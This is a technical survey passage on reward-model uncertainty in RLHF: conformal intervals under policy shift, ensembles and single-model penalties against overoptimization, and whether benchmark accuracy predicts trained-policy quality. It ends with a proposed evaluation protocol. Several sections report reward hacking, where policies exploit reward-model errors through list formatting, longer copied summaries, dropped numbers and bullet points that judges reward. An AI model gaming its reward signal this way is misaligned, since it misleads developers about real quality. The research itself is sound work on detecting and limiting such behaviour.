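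Fannjiang and colleagues tested the method on fluorescent proteins. They trained a model on 96 to 384 labelled proteins and then chose new ones with probability proportional to $\exp(\lambda \hat r)$, where $\hat r$ is the predicted brightness. This distribution is the KL-regularized optimum for a uniform reference policy, with $\lambda$ in place of $1/\tau$. For blue fluorescence, coverage stayed close to 90% and never exceeded 92.4%. But with 96 labels and $\lambda = 6$, many intervals spanned the whole range of brightness in the data, so they gave no information about the new protein's brightness.

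The practical option for language models is to keep the calibration data separate from the training data and use the ordinary density-ratio weights. Fannjiang and colleagues did this in a second experiment, on the shell proteins of a virus used in gene therapy. They trained a neural network on millions of labelled proteins and kept 10,000 others for calibration. Coverage was again very close to 90%, but at the strongest optimization more than 17% of the intervals were infinite.

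When a developer collects labels during training, the third round's responses depend on the labels from the first two. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) proves that suitable weights exist for any process with a known joint probability density. The weight of a case is the probability that it came last, given all the cases but not their order. Computing it means going through every possible order, and ten cases can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways.

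If only the choice of responses changes and the probability of each choice is known, the unknown rating probabilities cancel and most orderings of the cases need no separate calculation. Even then, about a billion terms remain with 1,000 initial cases and three rounds. The researchers therefore use only the most recent rounds, but the proof doesn't cover this approximation.

The protein experiments with a neural network started with 32 training cases and 32 calibration cases and added one labelled protein in each of ten rounds. Weights based on the last three or four rounds kept coverage at the target level, while unweighted intervals and weights based on one round did not. Some of the intervals were infinite here too. In separate experiments in which a model chose which cases to label next, the method maintained coverage for 70 rounds.

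### Adaptive conformal inference

Weighting fails if the ratings themselves change, as they do when a process reward model's target depends on the policy. Adaptive conformal inference makes no assumption about what changes. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, keep a running value $\alpha_t$ and give the response at time $t$ an interval with nominal level $1-\alpha_t$. Once its label arrives, they update

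$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the interval missed and 0 if it didn't. A miss widens the next interval and a hit narrows it slightly. With a target of 90% coverage, one miss cancels nine hits. A short run with a step size of $\gamma = 0.05$ looks like this:

| Response | $\alpha_t$ | Nominal level | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 90% | Miss |
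| 2 | 0.055 | 94.5% | Hit |
| 3 | 0.060 | 94% | Miss |
| 4 | 0.015 | 98.5% | Miss |
| 5 | −0.030 | Infinite interval | Hit |

Each hit then adds only 0.005, so the intervals for responses 5 to 10 are all infinite. Gibbs and Candès used a step size of 0.005 in their experiments, which makes the intervals adjust more slowly but less erratically.

The value $\alpha_t$ can never move far outside the range from 0 to 1. Below 0 the interval is infinite and can't miss, and above 1 it is empty and always misses. Adding up the updates then shows that hits and misses must nearly balance, whatever the data:

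$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^T \text{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1,\, 1-\alpha_1) + \gamma}{T\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.005$ and $\alpha_1 = 0.1$, the right side is $181/T$. After 1,000 labels, average coverage could be as low as 72%. Guaranteeing an average within one percentage point of 90% takes 18,100 labels.

Coverage can be correct on average but too low at a single checkpoint. If ten checkpoints have 500 labels each, with 92% coverage at the first nine and 72% at the tenth, average coverage is exactly 90%. This could happen if the early intervals are too wide, so that $\alpha_t$ climbs from 0.10 to 0.55, and the policy then finds responses with much larger errors. By the end $\alpha_t$ is back at 0.10, but the developer may release the tenth checkpoint, where 28% of the intervals missed. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes coverage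 on average over the stream of data as a weaker guarantee.

The method also needs a label for every response used in an update. Gibbs and Candès tested it on stock-market volatility, where a new label arrives free each trading day. Their intervals kept close to 90% coverage over two-year windows, while intervals with a fixed $\alpha$ failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. In policy training, someone has to pay for each label. If 1,000 labels are available at a checkpoint, ordinary split conformal prediction gives a coverage guarantee for that checkpoint, which adaptive conformal inference does not. The adaptive method is better suited to a deployed model that receives ratings continuously.

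### Conformal policy control

The remaining option is to restrict the policy instead of widening the intervals. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start from a reference policy $\pi_0$ with an acceptable average loss and an optimized policy $\pi_t$ whose average loss is unknown. The loss can be any bounded measure of harm or failure. For reward intervals, it could be 1 when an interval misses and 0 when it doesn't. They then cap the optimized policy's probabilities:

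$$\pi_t^{(\beta)}(y \mid x) \propto \min\big(\pi_t(y \mid x),\ \beta\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\big).$$

A very small cap $\beta$ gives the reference policy, and a very large one gives the optimized policy. The table shows the effect of $\beta = 2$ on a policy that writes three kinds of response.

| Kind of response | Intervals that miss | Reference policy | Optimized policy | Capped policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
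| Routine | 2% | 90% | 20% | 50% |
| Unusual | 10% | 8% | 40% | 40% |
| Very unusual | 50% | 2% | 40% | 10% |
| Miscoverage on all responses | | 3.6% | 24.4% | 10.0% |

The cap cuts the probabilities of the two unusual kinds to 16% and 4%, and rescaling all three probabilities to add up to 100% gives the last column. The largest density ratio falls from 20 to 5, and 1,000 calibration labels now count as about 360 instead of 100. The reference policy's miscoverage has to start below the tolerance, because if it were already 10%, the tolerance would allow no change to the policy.

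In practice the miss rates are unknown, so the algorithm chooses $\beta$ from labelled calibration cases:

1. Compute the density ratio between the two policies for each calibration case and for some unlabelled responses from the optimized policy.
2. Starting with the smallest $\beta$, calculate the weight $w_i$ of each calibration case, which is its probability under the capped policy divided by its probability under the policies that produced the calibration data.
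3. Check whether the weighted average loss is within the tolerance $\alpha$, counting the next response as if it had the largest possible weight $w_{\max}$ and the largest possible loss $B$:

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i \ell_i + w_{\max} B}{\sum_i w_i + w_{\max}} \le \alpha.$$

4. Raise $\beta$ until the check fails, and keep the last value that passed.

The search starts from the safe end because trying every $\beta$ and keeping the largest that passes would favour values whose loss the calibration data happen to underestimate, which is the optimizer's curse again. The check also prevents the policy from moving beyond what the data can support. With 1,000 calibration cases, a tolerance of 10% and a maximum loss of 1, the check fails once $w_{\max}$ exceeds about 111, even if no calibration interval misses.

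The researchers prove that the capped policy's expected loss is at most

$$\alpha + \max(\alpha,\, B-\alpha)\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ measures how much the chosen $\beta$ changes, in relative terms, when one calibration case is replaced by another. With $\alpha = 0.1$, $B = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.02$, expected miscoverage is at most 11.8%. This is an average over calibration sets and prompts, and it assumes exact weights. Over several rounds, exact weights are too expensive to compute, so the algorithm treats all the earlier policies as a single mixture and estimates $w_{\max}$ from samples.

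To sample from the capped policy, the developer generates responses from the optimized policy and rejects some of those whose density ratio exceeds the cap. In the table's example, this takes 2.5 attempts per accepted response. If a typical response had a density ratio of 22,000 and the cap were 100, it would take about 220 attempts. Drawing from the reference policy instead takes less compute when $\beta$ is small.

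Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues tested the method on designing artificial sequences, a stand-in for protein design. A language model of 14 million parameters wrote sequences of 32 tokens, and the loss was 1 for a sequence that broke the task's rules. Over 80% of the sequences soon broke the rules without control, but with control the share followed the chosen tolerance. Tolerances above 60% gave slightly better final sequences than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. A second experiment involved choosing training examples for a regression model on three datasets. The method kept violations at the 20% tolerance while the regression model's prediction error fell.

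These results are encouraging for using the method to limit rule-breaking. But a program checked the rules at no cost, and the tolerances that improved the sequences were very loose. The paper's third experiment, on medical question answering, filtered claims out of existing answers rather than controlling a policy. None of the experiments used a reward model's interval misses as the loss, so it is unknown how much reward a policy would give up to keep 90% coverage.

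### New labels and retrained reward models

A developer can recalibrate by labelling the current policy's responses, which requires neither density ratios nor the assumption that ratings stay the same. For best-of-16, 121 labelled winning responses are as useful as 1,000 old labels, and at 10 nats the old labels are hardly worth using. The guarantee applies only to the checkpoint that wrote the responses, so the developer has to decide when to collect more labels. A developer who uses intervals only to evaluate the final policy needs one calibration set, but pessimistic training needs valid lower bounds throughout.

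Recalibration corrects the intervals' coverage but does not change the reward model's scores. If the reward model has become poor at ranking the policy's responses, the recalibrated intervals will have the right coverage but be too wide to be useful. Improving the ranking requires changing the reward model.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a way to update the reward model as the policy changes, without new labels. It retrains the reward model on the old comparisons, weighting each pair by how likely the current policy is to produce it relative to the policy that generated it. Each weight is the product of the two responses' density ratios, so the logarithm of the effective sample size falls twice as fast as it would if single responses were weighted. For best-of-16 sampling, 1,000 comparisons would have an effective sample size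 of about 15.

The experiments avoid this problem by raising the weights to the power 0.001. A pair that is 485 million times as likely under the current policy then gets only 1.02 times the weight, and a second smoothing step brings the weights even closer to 1. The full method still improved the policy on a summarization task with a 1-billion-parameter model. A gold reward model preferred the policy's summaries to the reference summaries 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% for ordinary PPO, averaged over three runs.

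It's doubtful that the weights caused this. The method also changes the KL penalty to measure drift from the previous stage's policy instead of the initial one. In a separate single-run comparison, PPO won 59.6%, PPO with the new penalty 67.5% and the full method 71.7%, so the penalty alone accounts for about two thirds of the gain. The comparison doesn't include a reward model retrained with equal weights. Such a model might bring much of the remaining gain, because it may not share the errors that the policy has learned to exploit.

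Another approach adapts the reward model to the new responses without labels for them. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025), repeated adaptation during PPO sped up training and led to a higher true reward than a fixed reward model did. But unlabelled responses don't show whether people dislike a style the policy has just adopted.

In iterated RLHF, the developer collects preferences on the latest policy's responses, retrains the reward model and optimizes the policy again. In simulations with a gold reward model, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that overoptimization decreased with each iteration but never disappeared, and that the improvement levelled off after about three iterations. Restarting each iteration from the base policy was the most robust choice, although it left less flexibility for optimization.

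None of these retraining studies measured interval coverage. Retraining changes the reward model's errors, so the old conformal threshold no longer applies, even to responses from the reference policy. If a developer buys 1,000 new labels and retrains on all of them, none are left to calibrate the new model. Keeping 200 for calibration leaves 800 for retraining, and the realized coverage then has a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points.

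## Experiments linking reward uncertainty to policy quality

Since 2023, researchers have tested whether accounting for reward uncertainty improves the trained policy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) and *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) use ensembles of reward models. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) estimates uncertainty from a single model. All three compare the resulting policies, but none includes coverage among its main results.

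| | Coste and colleagues | Eisenstein and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward models | Five, of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters | Five, of 220 million to 3 billion parameters | One, of 7 billion parameters |
| Reference label | Gold reward model of 7 billion parameters | Larger reward model trained on the same data, and a prompted PaLM 2 | Gold reward model of 13 billion parameters; in a second experiment, GPT-4 and people |
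| Optimization | Best-of-N up to 12,500 (8.4 nats), 3,000 PPO steps | Best-of-N up to 64 (3.2 nats), PPO roughly to convergence | PPO |
| Coverage | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

### Worst-case and variance-penalized ensembles

Coste and colleagues used open models to repeat Gao and colleagues' gold-reward experiment. The gold model labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, and the researchers trained five proxy reward models on these labels, each with a different random seed. In some runs they flipped a quarter of the labels before training, because human annotators usually agree only 60–75% of the time.

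Three methods combined the five scores into one reward: the mean, the minimum (worst-case optimization), and the mean minus $\lambda$ times the variance (uncertainty-weighted optimization).

The minimum of the five proxy scores is a lower bound on the reward unless all five proxies overestimate it. If their errors are independent and each proxy overestimates half the time, all five overestimate for one response in 32, so the bound holds for 97% of responses. If the errors are normal and correlated, the bound holds for 83% of responses at a correlation of 0.5 and about 65% at 0.9. The bound's reliability therefore depends on the correlation between the errors, which can't be determined from the scores alone.

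The variance penalty has no fixed nominal level. With $\lambda = 0.5$, which worked best for best-of-N, the penalty is 0.02, or a tenth of a standard deviation, if the five scores have a standard deviation of 0.2. If they have a standard deviation of 2, the penalty is 2, or one standard deviation. As lower bounds on a normally distributed reward, the penalized scores would hold 54% and 84% of the time, respectively.

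In best-of-N sampling, ensembles of 44-million-parameter proxy reward models raised the final gold reward by up to about 30% over a single proxy when the labels were clean, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of them were flipped. The two conservative rewards, the ensemble minimum and the variance penalty, showed no overoptimization even at N = 12,500. Optimizing the ensemble mean led to overoptimization when labels were flipped.

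In PPO, the conservative rewards reduced overoptimization but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01, which barely reduced the gold reward. A single proxy needed a penalty 20 times as large, which made the final policy noticeably worse.

The mean is a useful control because it uses the ensemble but ignores the disagreement within it. With clean labels, it achieved similar gains to the other two in best-of-N, so averaging probably explains most of the benefit in that setting. In the earlier example of 16 equally good responses, the winner's score was 1.8 too high. Averaging five proxies, without any uncertainty penalty, reduces this excess to 0.8 if their errors are independent, but only to 1.7 if the errors have a correlation of 0.9.

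Coste and colleagues also tracked the variance among the proxies during PPO. With clean labels, the variance nearly tripled when the policy optimized the mean, so an interval proportional to the standard deviation would have become about 1.7 times as wide. In their main results, they don't compare this growth with the growth in the proxies' error, so the interval might still have been too narrow.

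With flipped labels and the variance penalty, the variance rose by only about 20%. This result is hard to interpret because the penalty favours responses on which the five proxies agree, and they may agree because they are right or because they share an error.

Coverage would not be easy to measure afterwards, even though the gold model scored the responses. As in Gao and colleagues' experiment, the labels recorded which gold score was higher but not by how much. With a quarter of the labels flipped at random, the Bradley-Terry loss pulls every reward difference towards $\log 3 \approx 1.1$, regardless of the size of the gold difference. An interval around the predicted difference therefore has no clear gold value to contain.

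Later work reduced the compute that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) put three linear heads on one 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and used a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. Over 15 epochs of PPO, averaged over three seeds, gold reward again rose and then fell under standard training, while the three heads largely avoided the fall. This experiment also compared gold reward and did not measure coverage. The two conservative objectives stayed in use, and *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes them as the more effective ways to combine an ensemble.

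### Errors that the whole ensemble shares

The members of these ensembles all started from one pretrained language model, which could lead them to make the same errors. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this by pretraining five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed. They fine-tuned each model five times, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. A *pretrain ensemble* combines five reward models with different pretraining, and a *finetune ensemble* combines five with the same pretraining. Training used the same penalty as *RewardUQ* to keep the models' zero points comparable.

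The 25 models had similar accuracy on held-out data. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest ones averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining ranked the same 16 responses, they put different responses first more than half the time. Their rankings of the policy's responses diverged further during RLHF, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

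Pretrain ensembles produced the best policies. When outputs were scored by the larger reward model, best-of-N selection with a single 3-billion-parameter reward model beat the starting policy on 85.3% of the Reddit posts. Selecting by an ensemble's mean score raised this to 87.3% for a finetune ensemble and 90% for a pretrain ensemble.

Penalizing disagreement added little. Averaging the scores was usually the best way to combine them, or close to it, and taking the minimum was generally worse. Subtracting a standard deviation helped slightly for the smaller models on the Reddit task. These results favour uncertainty penalties less than those of Coste and colleagues, although their best-of-N experiments went to 8.4 nats and these only to 3.2. The labels here also came from people, who tend to disagree most about close pairs, whereas random flips are as common on easy pairs as on close ones.

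The results also depended on the reference label. The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the ensemble, so it could share the ensemble's errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated part of the evaluation using PaLM 2, which was not trained on those data, to compare responses in both orders. These comparisons also favoured the ensembles' policies over those from single models, but they revealed more reward hacking in RLHF than evaluation with the larger reward model did. A coverage test that used the larger reward model as its reference could likewise be too favourable, because the reference could share the ensemble's errors.

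The most informative part of the study is a set of errors that no ensemble corrected:

- When the researchers trained an assistant for helpfulness, about half of its answers became lists, compared with about 8% of the responses in the preference data.
- Reddit summaries became twice as long and copied passages about twice as long from the original post.
- News summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and dropped numbers, which leaves fewer claims that could be wrong.

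In each case, most ensemble members scored the change as an improvement, so an interval based on their disagreement would be narrow and in the wrong place. Suppose each member's error has a standard deviation of 1 and any two errors have a correlation of 0.9. The members' scores then have a spread of about 0.32 standard deviations, but the error of their mean has a standard deviation of 0.96. An interval extending 1.645 times the typical spread on either side of the mean contains the true reward for about 41% of responses, before any optimization.

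Eisenstein and colleagues' explanation is that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the decision boundary but underestimate it far from the training data. Training can lead the policy to produce responses for which all ensemble members extrapolate in the same wrong direction. They suspect that Monte Carlo dropout has the same problem, and they recommend methods that explicitly measure distance from the preference data.

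### Uncertainty from a single reward model

The method of Zhang and colleagues does measure distance from the data, and it needs only one reward model. Like the Laplace approximation, it uses the features $z$ that the language model computes for a prompt and response. The uncertainty is

$$u(x,y) = b\sqrt{z^\top M^{-1} z}, \qquad M = \lambda I + \sum_i \big(z_i^+ z_i^{+\top} + z_i^- z_i^{-\top}\big),$$

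where $b$ sets the size of the interval. A theorem says that the error in the reward is at most $u$ plus a constant, with probability $1-\delta$, if the network is infinitely wide and satisfies a further technical condition. The researchers drop the constant because it is the same for every response. That is harmless for comparing responses, but the remaining interval no longer has a stated coverage level.

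The matrix $M$ also overstates the evidence in the comparisons, because it adds up the features of single responses, whereas the Laplace formula uses the differences within pairs. Suppose that in 400 pairs both responses are equally formal, with a value of 1 for that feature. These pairs provide no information about whether people like formality. With $\lambda = 1$, the Laplace uncertainty for that feature stays at 1, but $M$ counts the 800 responses as 800 observations and gives $b/\sqrt{801}$, or about $0.035b$. If the policy then becomes less formal, the penalty for the change will be small.

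The simplest way to use $u$ is to subtract a penalty from each response's reward. Zhang and colleagues propose a less cautious alternative, AdvPO, which asks how bad the policy's *average* reward could plausibly be. Let $\hat\theta$ be the reward model's last-layer weights and $g$ the average features of the policy's responses minus the average features of some reference responses, such as good answers written by people. The worst average advantage over all plausible weights is

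$$\hat\theta^\top g - b\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1} g},$$

and AdvPO maximizes this along with the usual KL penalty.

Suppose an uncertain feature has a value of 1 in half of a policy's responses and −1 in the other half, and averages 0 in the reference responses. Penalizing each response separately would lower every reward, but AdvPO applies no penalty because errors about this feature cancel in the average. It also subtracts the reference responses' reward, which removes the arbitrary zero point. AdvPO therefore addresses both errors that responses share and the lack of an absolute reward, which separate intervals for single responses leave unsolved.

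In the first experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with PPO and recorded the proxy reward, the gold reward and the uncertainty every ten steps. The uncertainty grew as the gap between the two rewards grew. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models tracked the gap less well on the Reddit task, and increasing the ensemble to five models didn't fix this. However, uncertainty can correlate with the error without giving good coverage. For example, an interval whose half-width is always a tenth of the error correlates perfectly with the error but never contains the gold reward.

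In the second experiment, the reward models learned from human preferences, and GPT-4 and human judges compared the policies. The table gives the win and loss percentages for the first policy in each row, with ties left out.

| Comparison | Anthropic HH (dialogue) | TL;DR (Reddit summaries) |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on each response against PPO | 33.5 to 27.0 | 50 to 30 |
| AdvPO against PPO | 31.0 to 20.0 | 75 to 18 |
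| AdvPO against a penalty on each response | 36.0 to 24.5 | 67 to 30 |
| AdvPO against PPO with reference responses | 35.5 to 25.0 | 55 to 39 |

The last row is the fairest test of the uncertainty estimate, because both methods use the reference responses. On the Reddit task, AdvPO's lead shrinks from 57 points to 16. If the 16-point lead comes from 100 prompts, which would explain the whole-number percentages, its standard error is nearly 10 points, and the true difference could plausibly be zero.

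The comparison also suggests that the reference responses helped ordinary PPO considerably. This is surprising, because subtracting a reference response's reward from the reward of every response to the same prompt doesn't change which policy is best. The subtraction may have made training more stable. Whatever the reason, much of AdvPO's advantage over PPO on this task doesn't depend on uncertainty.

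### Calibrated rewards in later training runs

Later researchers built intervals and probabilities with clearer targets, but few also trained a policy and checked the intervals on its responses. UARM has no published training run, and *RewardUQ* deliberately excluded policy training. Language models were trained with LatentCP-DPO, but their answers scored almost the same as those of models trained with DPO.

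The two closest attempts to measure both interval coverage and policy quality are from 2026. Lee and colleagues measured coverage during training, but only in a toy task. Agnihotri and Kapoor tracked a judge's calibration while training a language model, but their judge gives a probability that an answer is correct, not an interval, so they could not test coverage.

Larger experiments have studied a different static score, a reward model's accuracy on a benchmark. They provide the best available evidence of how well any test on fixed responses can predict the outcome of training.

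### Benchmark accuracy and best-of-N

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Five categories cover factual accuracy, following precise instructions, mathematics, safety and staying on topic. In the sixth, ties, several answers are equally correct, and the score also depends on whether the gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones.

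To test whether the benchmark predicts best-of-N performance, the researchers generated 16 responses per prompt with one 8-billion-parameter policy. They then used 113 reward models to choose among these responses on seven standard tests, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the average result of its choices was 0.87.

This is strong evidence that benchmark accuracy is useful for best-of-N, but best-of-N is also the easiest case. Choosing the best of 16 responses is nearly the same task as choosing the best of four, and the policy doesn't change, so the distribution shifts by at most 1.8 nats. The 113 models also ranged from weak to strong, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain than among the few models a developer is seriously considering.

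### Why PPO is harder to predict

Malik and colleagues then trained the same policy with PPO against 17 reward models. The policy started with an average of 54.1 on nine tests, and a comparable model trained with DPO reached 60.3. Weak reward models produced worse policies, but once a reward model scored about 50 on the benchmark, a higher score made little difference. Reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all brought the policy to roughly the DPO level.

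Some reward models with top scores did much worse. They had started from a language model of a different lineage than the policy's, or had learned from prompts unlike those used in PPO. Changing the KL penalty didn't close the gap. The researchers found the same pattern with other benchmarks and concluded that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good RLHF.

For each reward model, the researchers report the best checkpoint across several training settings, which makes PPO look safer than it may be. If a policy improves for a while and then collapses, its best checkpoint comes from before the collapse. The plateau therefore means that many reward models can guide a policy to a similar peak, but not that they are equally safe to keep optimizing.

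Malik and colleagues also point to an earlier finding that both the accuracy of a reward model and the variance of the scores it gives to one policy's responses matter in RLHF. Variance matters because a policy learns little from nearly equal rewards. An uncertainty penalty can reduce this variance, as in the extreme case of the UARM example with full-width intervals, where all four advantages almost vanished.

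Preference Proxy Evaluations, a 2024 benchmark by Frick and colleagues, compared reward-model metrics with the quality of policies trained by DPO. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) objects that DPO learns from a fixed dataset, so the comparison gives little information about training in which the policy keeps generating new responses for the reward model to score.

### Equal accuracy, opposite outcomes

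Lai and colleagues give the clearest example of that limitation. They compared two judges, language models that explain their reasoning and then name the better of two responses. Qwen3-14B was right on 74.1% of pairs from HelpSteer3, and RRM-32B, a specialized judge more than twice its size, was right on 74.7%. Their scores were 87.9% and 88.5% on RewardBench 2, and 65.2% and 65.1% on the human-preference part of Preference Proxy Evaluations.

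The researchers trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with each judge. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy's average score on tests of general ability, science, coding and instruction following improved with Qwen3-14B as the judge and collapsed with RRM-32B.

To find out why, they checked the judges' reasons as well as their verdicts. For example, a judge may correctly prefer a comforting reply to a clinical one only because the comforting reply has bullet points. On HelpSteer3, 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had reasons that didn't match a reference explanation, compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-14B. The gap was similar or larger on the other two benchmarks. If a judge favors replies with bullet points regardless of their content, a policy can get a higher reward just by adding them.

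They then trained judges of 8 and 14 billion parameters in two ways, rewarding either correct verdicts alone or correct verdicts with matching reasons (R-Align). For each judge, the table shows two scores on HelpSteer3 and the average result of a policy trained with that judge. The policy averaged 53.9 before training.

| Judge | Correct verdict | Correct verdict and matching reason | Trained policy |
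|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, no judge training | 72.9% | 39.5% | 58.1 |
| 8B, trained on verdicts | 72.9% | 40.4% | 57.6 |
| 8B, R-Align | 73.1% | 47.8% | 59.7 |
| 14B, no judge training | 74.1% | 44.5% | 59.1 |
| 14B, trained on verdicts | 75.5% | 40.1% | 59.4 |
| 14B, R-Align | 76.3% | 54.0% | 61.7 |

Training the 14B judge on verdicts made it more accurate but made its reasons worse, and the policy barely improved. R-Align improved both accuracy and reasons, and it produced the best policy at each size.

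Lai and colleagues also correlated the scores with policy quality across seven judges, these six and RRM-32B. The correlations were only 0.22 to 0.38 for accuracy but 0.92 to 0.96 for the stricter score. Recalculating them from the published scores without RRM-32B shows that this one judge accounts for most of the difference.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, seven judges | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Stricter score, seven judges | Stricter score, without RRM-32B |
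|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

Among the six related judges, accuracy predicts policy quality reasonably well, and the stricter score does only somewhat better. Accuracy missed the one judge whose policy collapsed. Developers most need to catch such collapses, but a single case can't show that the stricter score would catch others. With seven judges, a correlation of 0.37 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.5 to 0.9.

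The stricter score also depends heavily on one model. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations and decided whether a judge's reasons matched them, although the researchers checked its decisions against human annotators. Part of a judge's score may therefore reflect how closely its reasoning resembles Gemini's.

### A benchmark for personal preferences

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a reward model can tell which of two good answers suits a particular user. The preferred answer meets that user's known criteria, and the other is designed not to. The best model tested was right on at most 75.9% of pairs in any of the three subject areas.

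The experiments used six reward models for best-of-16 and PPO with a 0.5-billion-parameter policy. A 32-billion-parameter language model judged the results against each user's criteria. Spearman's rank correlation ($\rho$) between benchmark accuracy and policy quality was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO.

These numbers don't support the paper's description of its benchmark as a "faithful predictor" of how a reward model will steer a policy. Putting six models in random order gives a rank correlation of at least 0.26 about a third of the time and at least 0.37 about a quarter of the time. Two older benchmarks had lower correlations, between 0.03 and 0.14, but six models are too few to establish that difference either. The paper's confidence intervals are for each model's accuracy over roughly a thousand questions and leave out the uncertainty from having only six models.

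InternLM2-7B had the highest accuracy of the six reward models and gave the best policy with both methods. InternLM2-1.8B gave the second-best policy with both methods, although its accuracy was the lowest, averaging 54.4%, barely above chance. InternLM2-20B was much more accurate, at 65.9%, but gave the worst policy.

PPO training against two of the six reward models made the policy worse. With an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, the policy's score rose from 0.15 to 0.36 on lifestyle questions but fell from 0.14 to 0.02 on questions about society. The runs had no KL penalty, which probably made the outcomes more extreme, and other random seeds might change the ranking.

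### From accuracy to coverage

None of these benchmark studies measured coverage, and accuracy is not a substitute for it. Multiplying all of a reward model's scores by ten doesn't change which response in each pair scores higher, so accuracy stays the same. But if the intervals keep their old width, nearly all of them may no longer contain the true reward. Two reward models that are both right on 74% of pairs could have intervals with 95% and 30% coverage.

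Benchmark accuracy predicted best-of-16 results, where the candidates came from an unchanged policy, but was much less reliable for predicting PPO results. Like benchmark accuracy, held-out coverage is an average over fixed responses, so it probably has the same weakness. RRM-32B had looked normal on three benchmarks, although many of its correct verdicts came with reasons that didn't match the reference explanations. Intervals calibrated on fixed responses could also look normal despite a flaw that the calibration test doesn't detect.

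Calibration also makes held-out coverage a worse predictor of policy quality. If a developer calibrates 113 reward models with split conformal prediction at the 90% level, all of them will have about 90% coverage on similar data. The small remaining differences come from random variation in the calibration sample, so they can't predict which models train better policies.

Less accurate reward models would need wider calibrated intervals, so average width might predict best-of-N performance about as well as accuracy does, and fail to predict PPO results in the same cases. Coverage on the policy's own responses could also differ between models. If two judges like Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B had intervals, a drop in this coverage might distinguish them before the policy's test scores did. Testing this would require collecting reference labels during training.

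## Designing an evaluation of coverage and policy quality together

The evaluation proposed here would measure interval coverage and policy quality on the same responses at several points during training. Its parts come from published experiments, but nobody appears to have run all of it on a language model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) recommends evaluating both the reward model and the policy, because a good policy often doesn't require a perfectly accurate reward model. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a severe shift during policy optimization may make UARM's intervals less reliable, and this evaluation would measure any such loss of reliability.

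The best template is the experiment behind Preference Proxy Evaluations, a benchmark for reward models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared nine reward models by training the same 8-billion-parameter language model with each. Every reward model scored the same 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and its highest-scoring response was paired with a lower-ranked one for DPO training. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two anonymous answers, then cast 12,190 votes on the resulting policies. Because everything else in the training was the same, any difference between the policies came from the reward models or from chance. The proposal also holds the rest of training constant, and adds intervals, reinforcement learning and repeated measurement.

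### The protocol

1. Before any training, write down the target, the nominal level, the checkpoints, the comparisons and the number of random seeds. In this example, the target is one annotator's rating on a seven-point scale and the nominal level is 90%.
2. Set aside evaluation prompts that play no part in training the reward model or the policy.
3. Train the policy with reinforcement learning, using the interval's lower bound as the reward. Start the reward model and the policy from the same family of language models, since Malik and colleagues found that a mismatch can ruin PPO training.
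4. Save the policy when its KL divergence from the reference policy first reaches 2, 5, 10 and 20 nats.
5. Sample one response to each evaluation prompt from the reference policy and from each saved checkpoint.
6. Mix the responses, hide where they came from, and collect one rating for each from annotators who did not label the training data.
7. Report coverage, the share of ratings below the lower bound, the average overestimate (score minus rating), the average width and the average rating, all against KL divergence.

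KL divergence is a better scale than training steps because a cautious policy moves more slowly. After 500 steps, one run might be at 5 nats and another at 20. Estimating KL divergence also takes no labels.

One rating per response is enough to test the interval and estimate the policy's average reward, but annotators' noise can hide errors in the score. Suppose the difference between score and rating is normal with a standard deviation of 1.2, so that intervals of ± 2.0 have 90% coverage. If training then makes every score 0.3 points too high, coverage falls by only about one percentage point, too little to detect with 384 ratings. With the same ratings, the average overestimate has a standard error of 0.06, so a value of 0.3 would be easy to detect. The protocol therefore reports overestimates separately.

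The ratings must not influence training. If the developer uses them to recalibrate the intervals or choose a penalty, a fair test of the result needs new ratings.

### How many labels it takes

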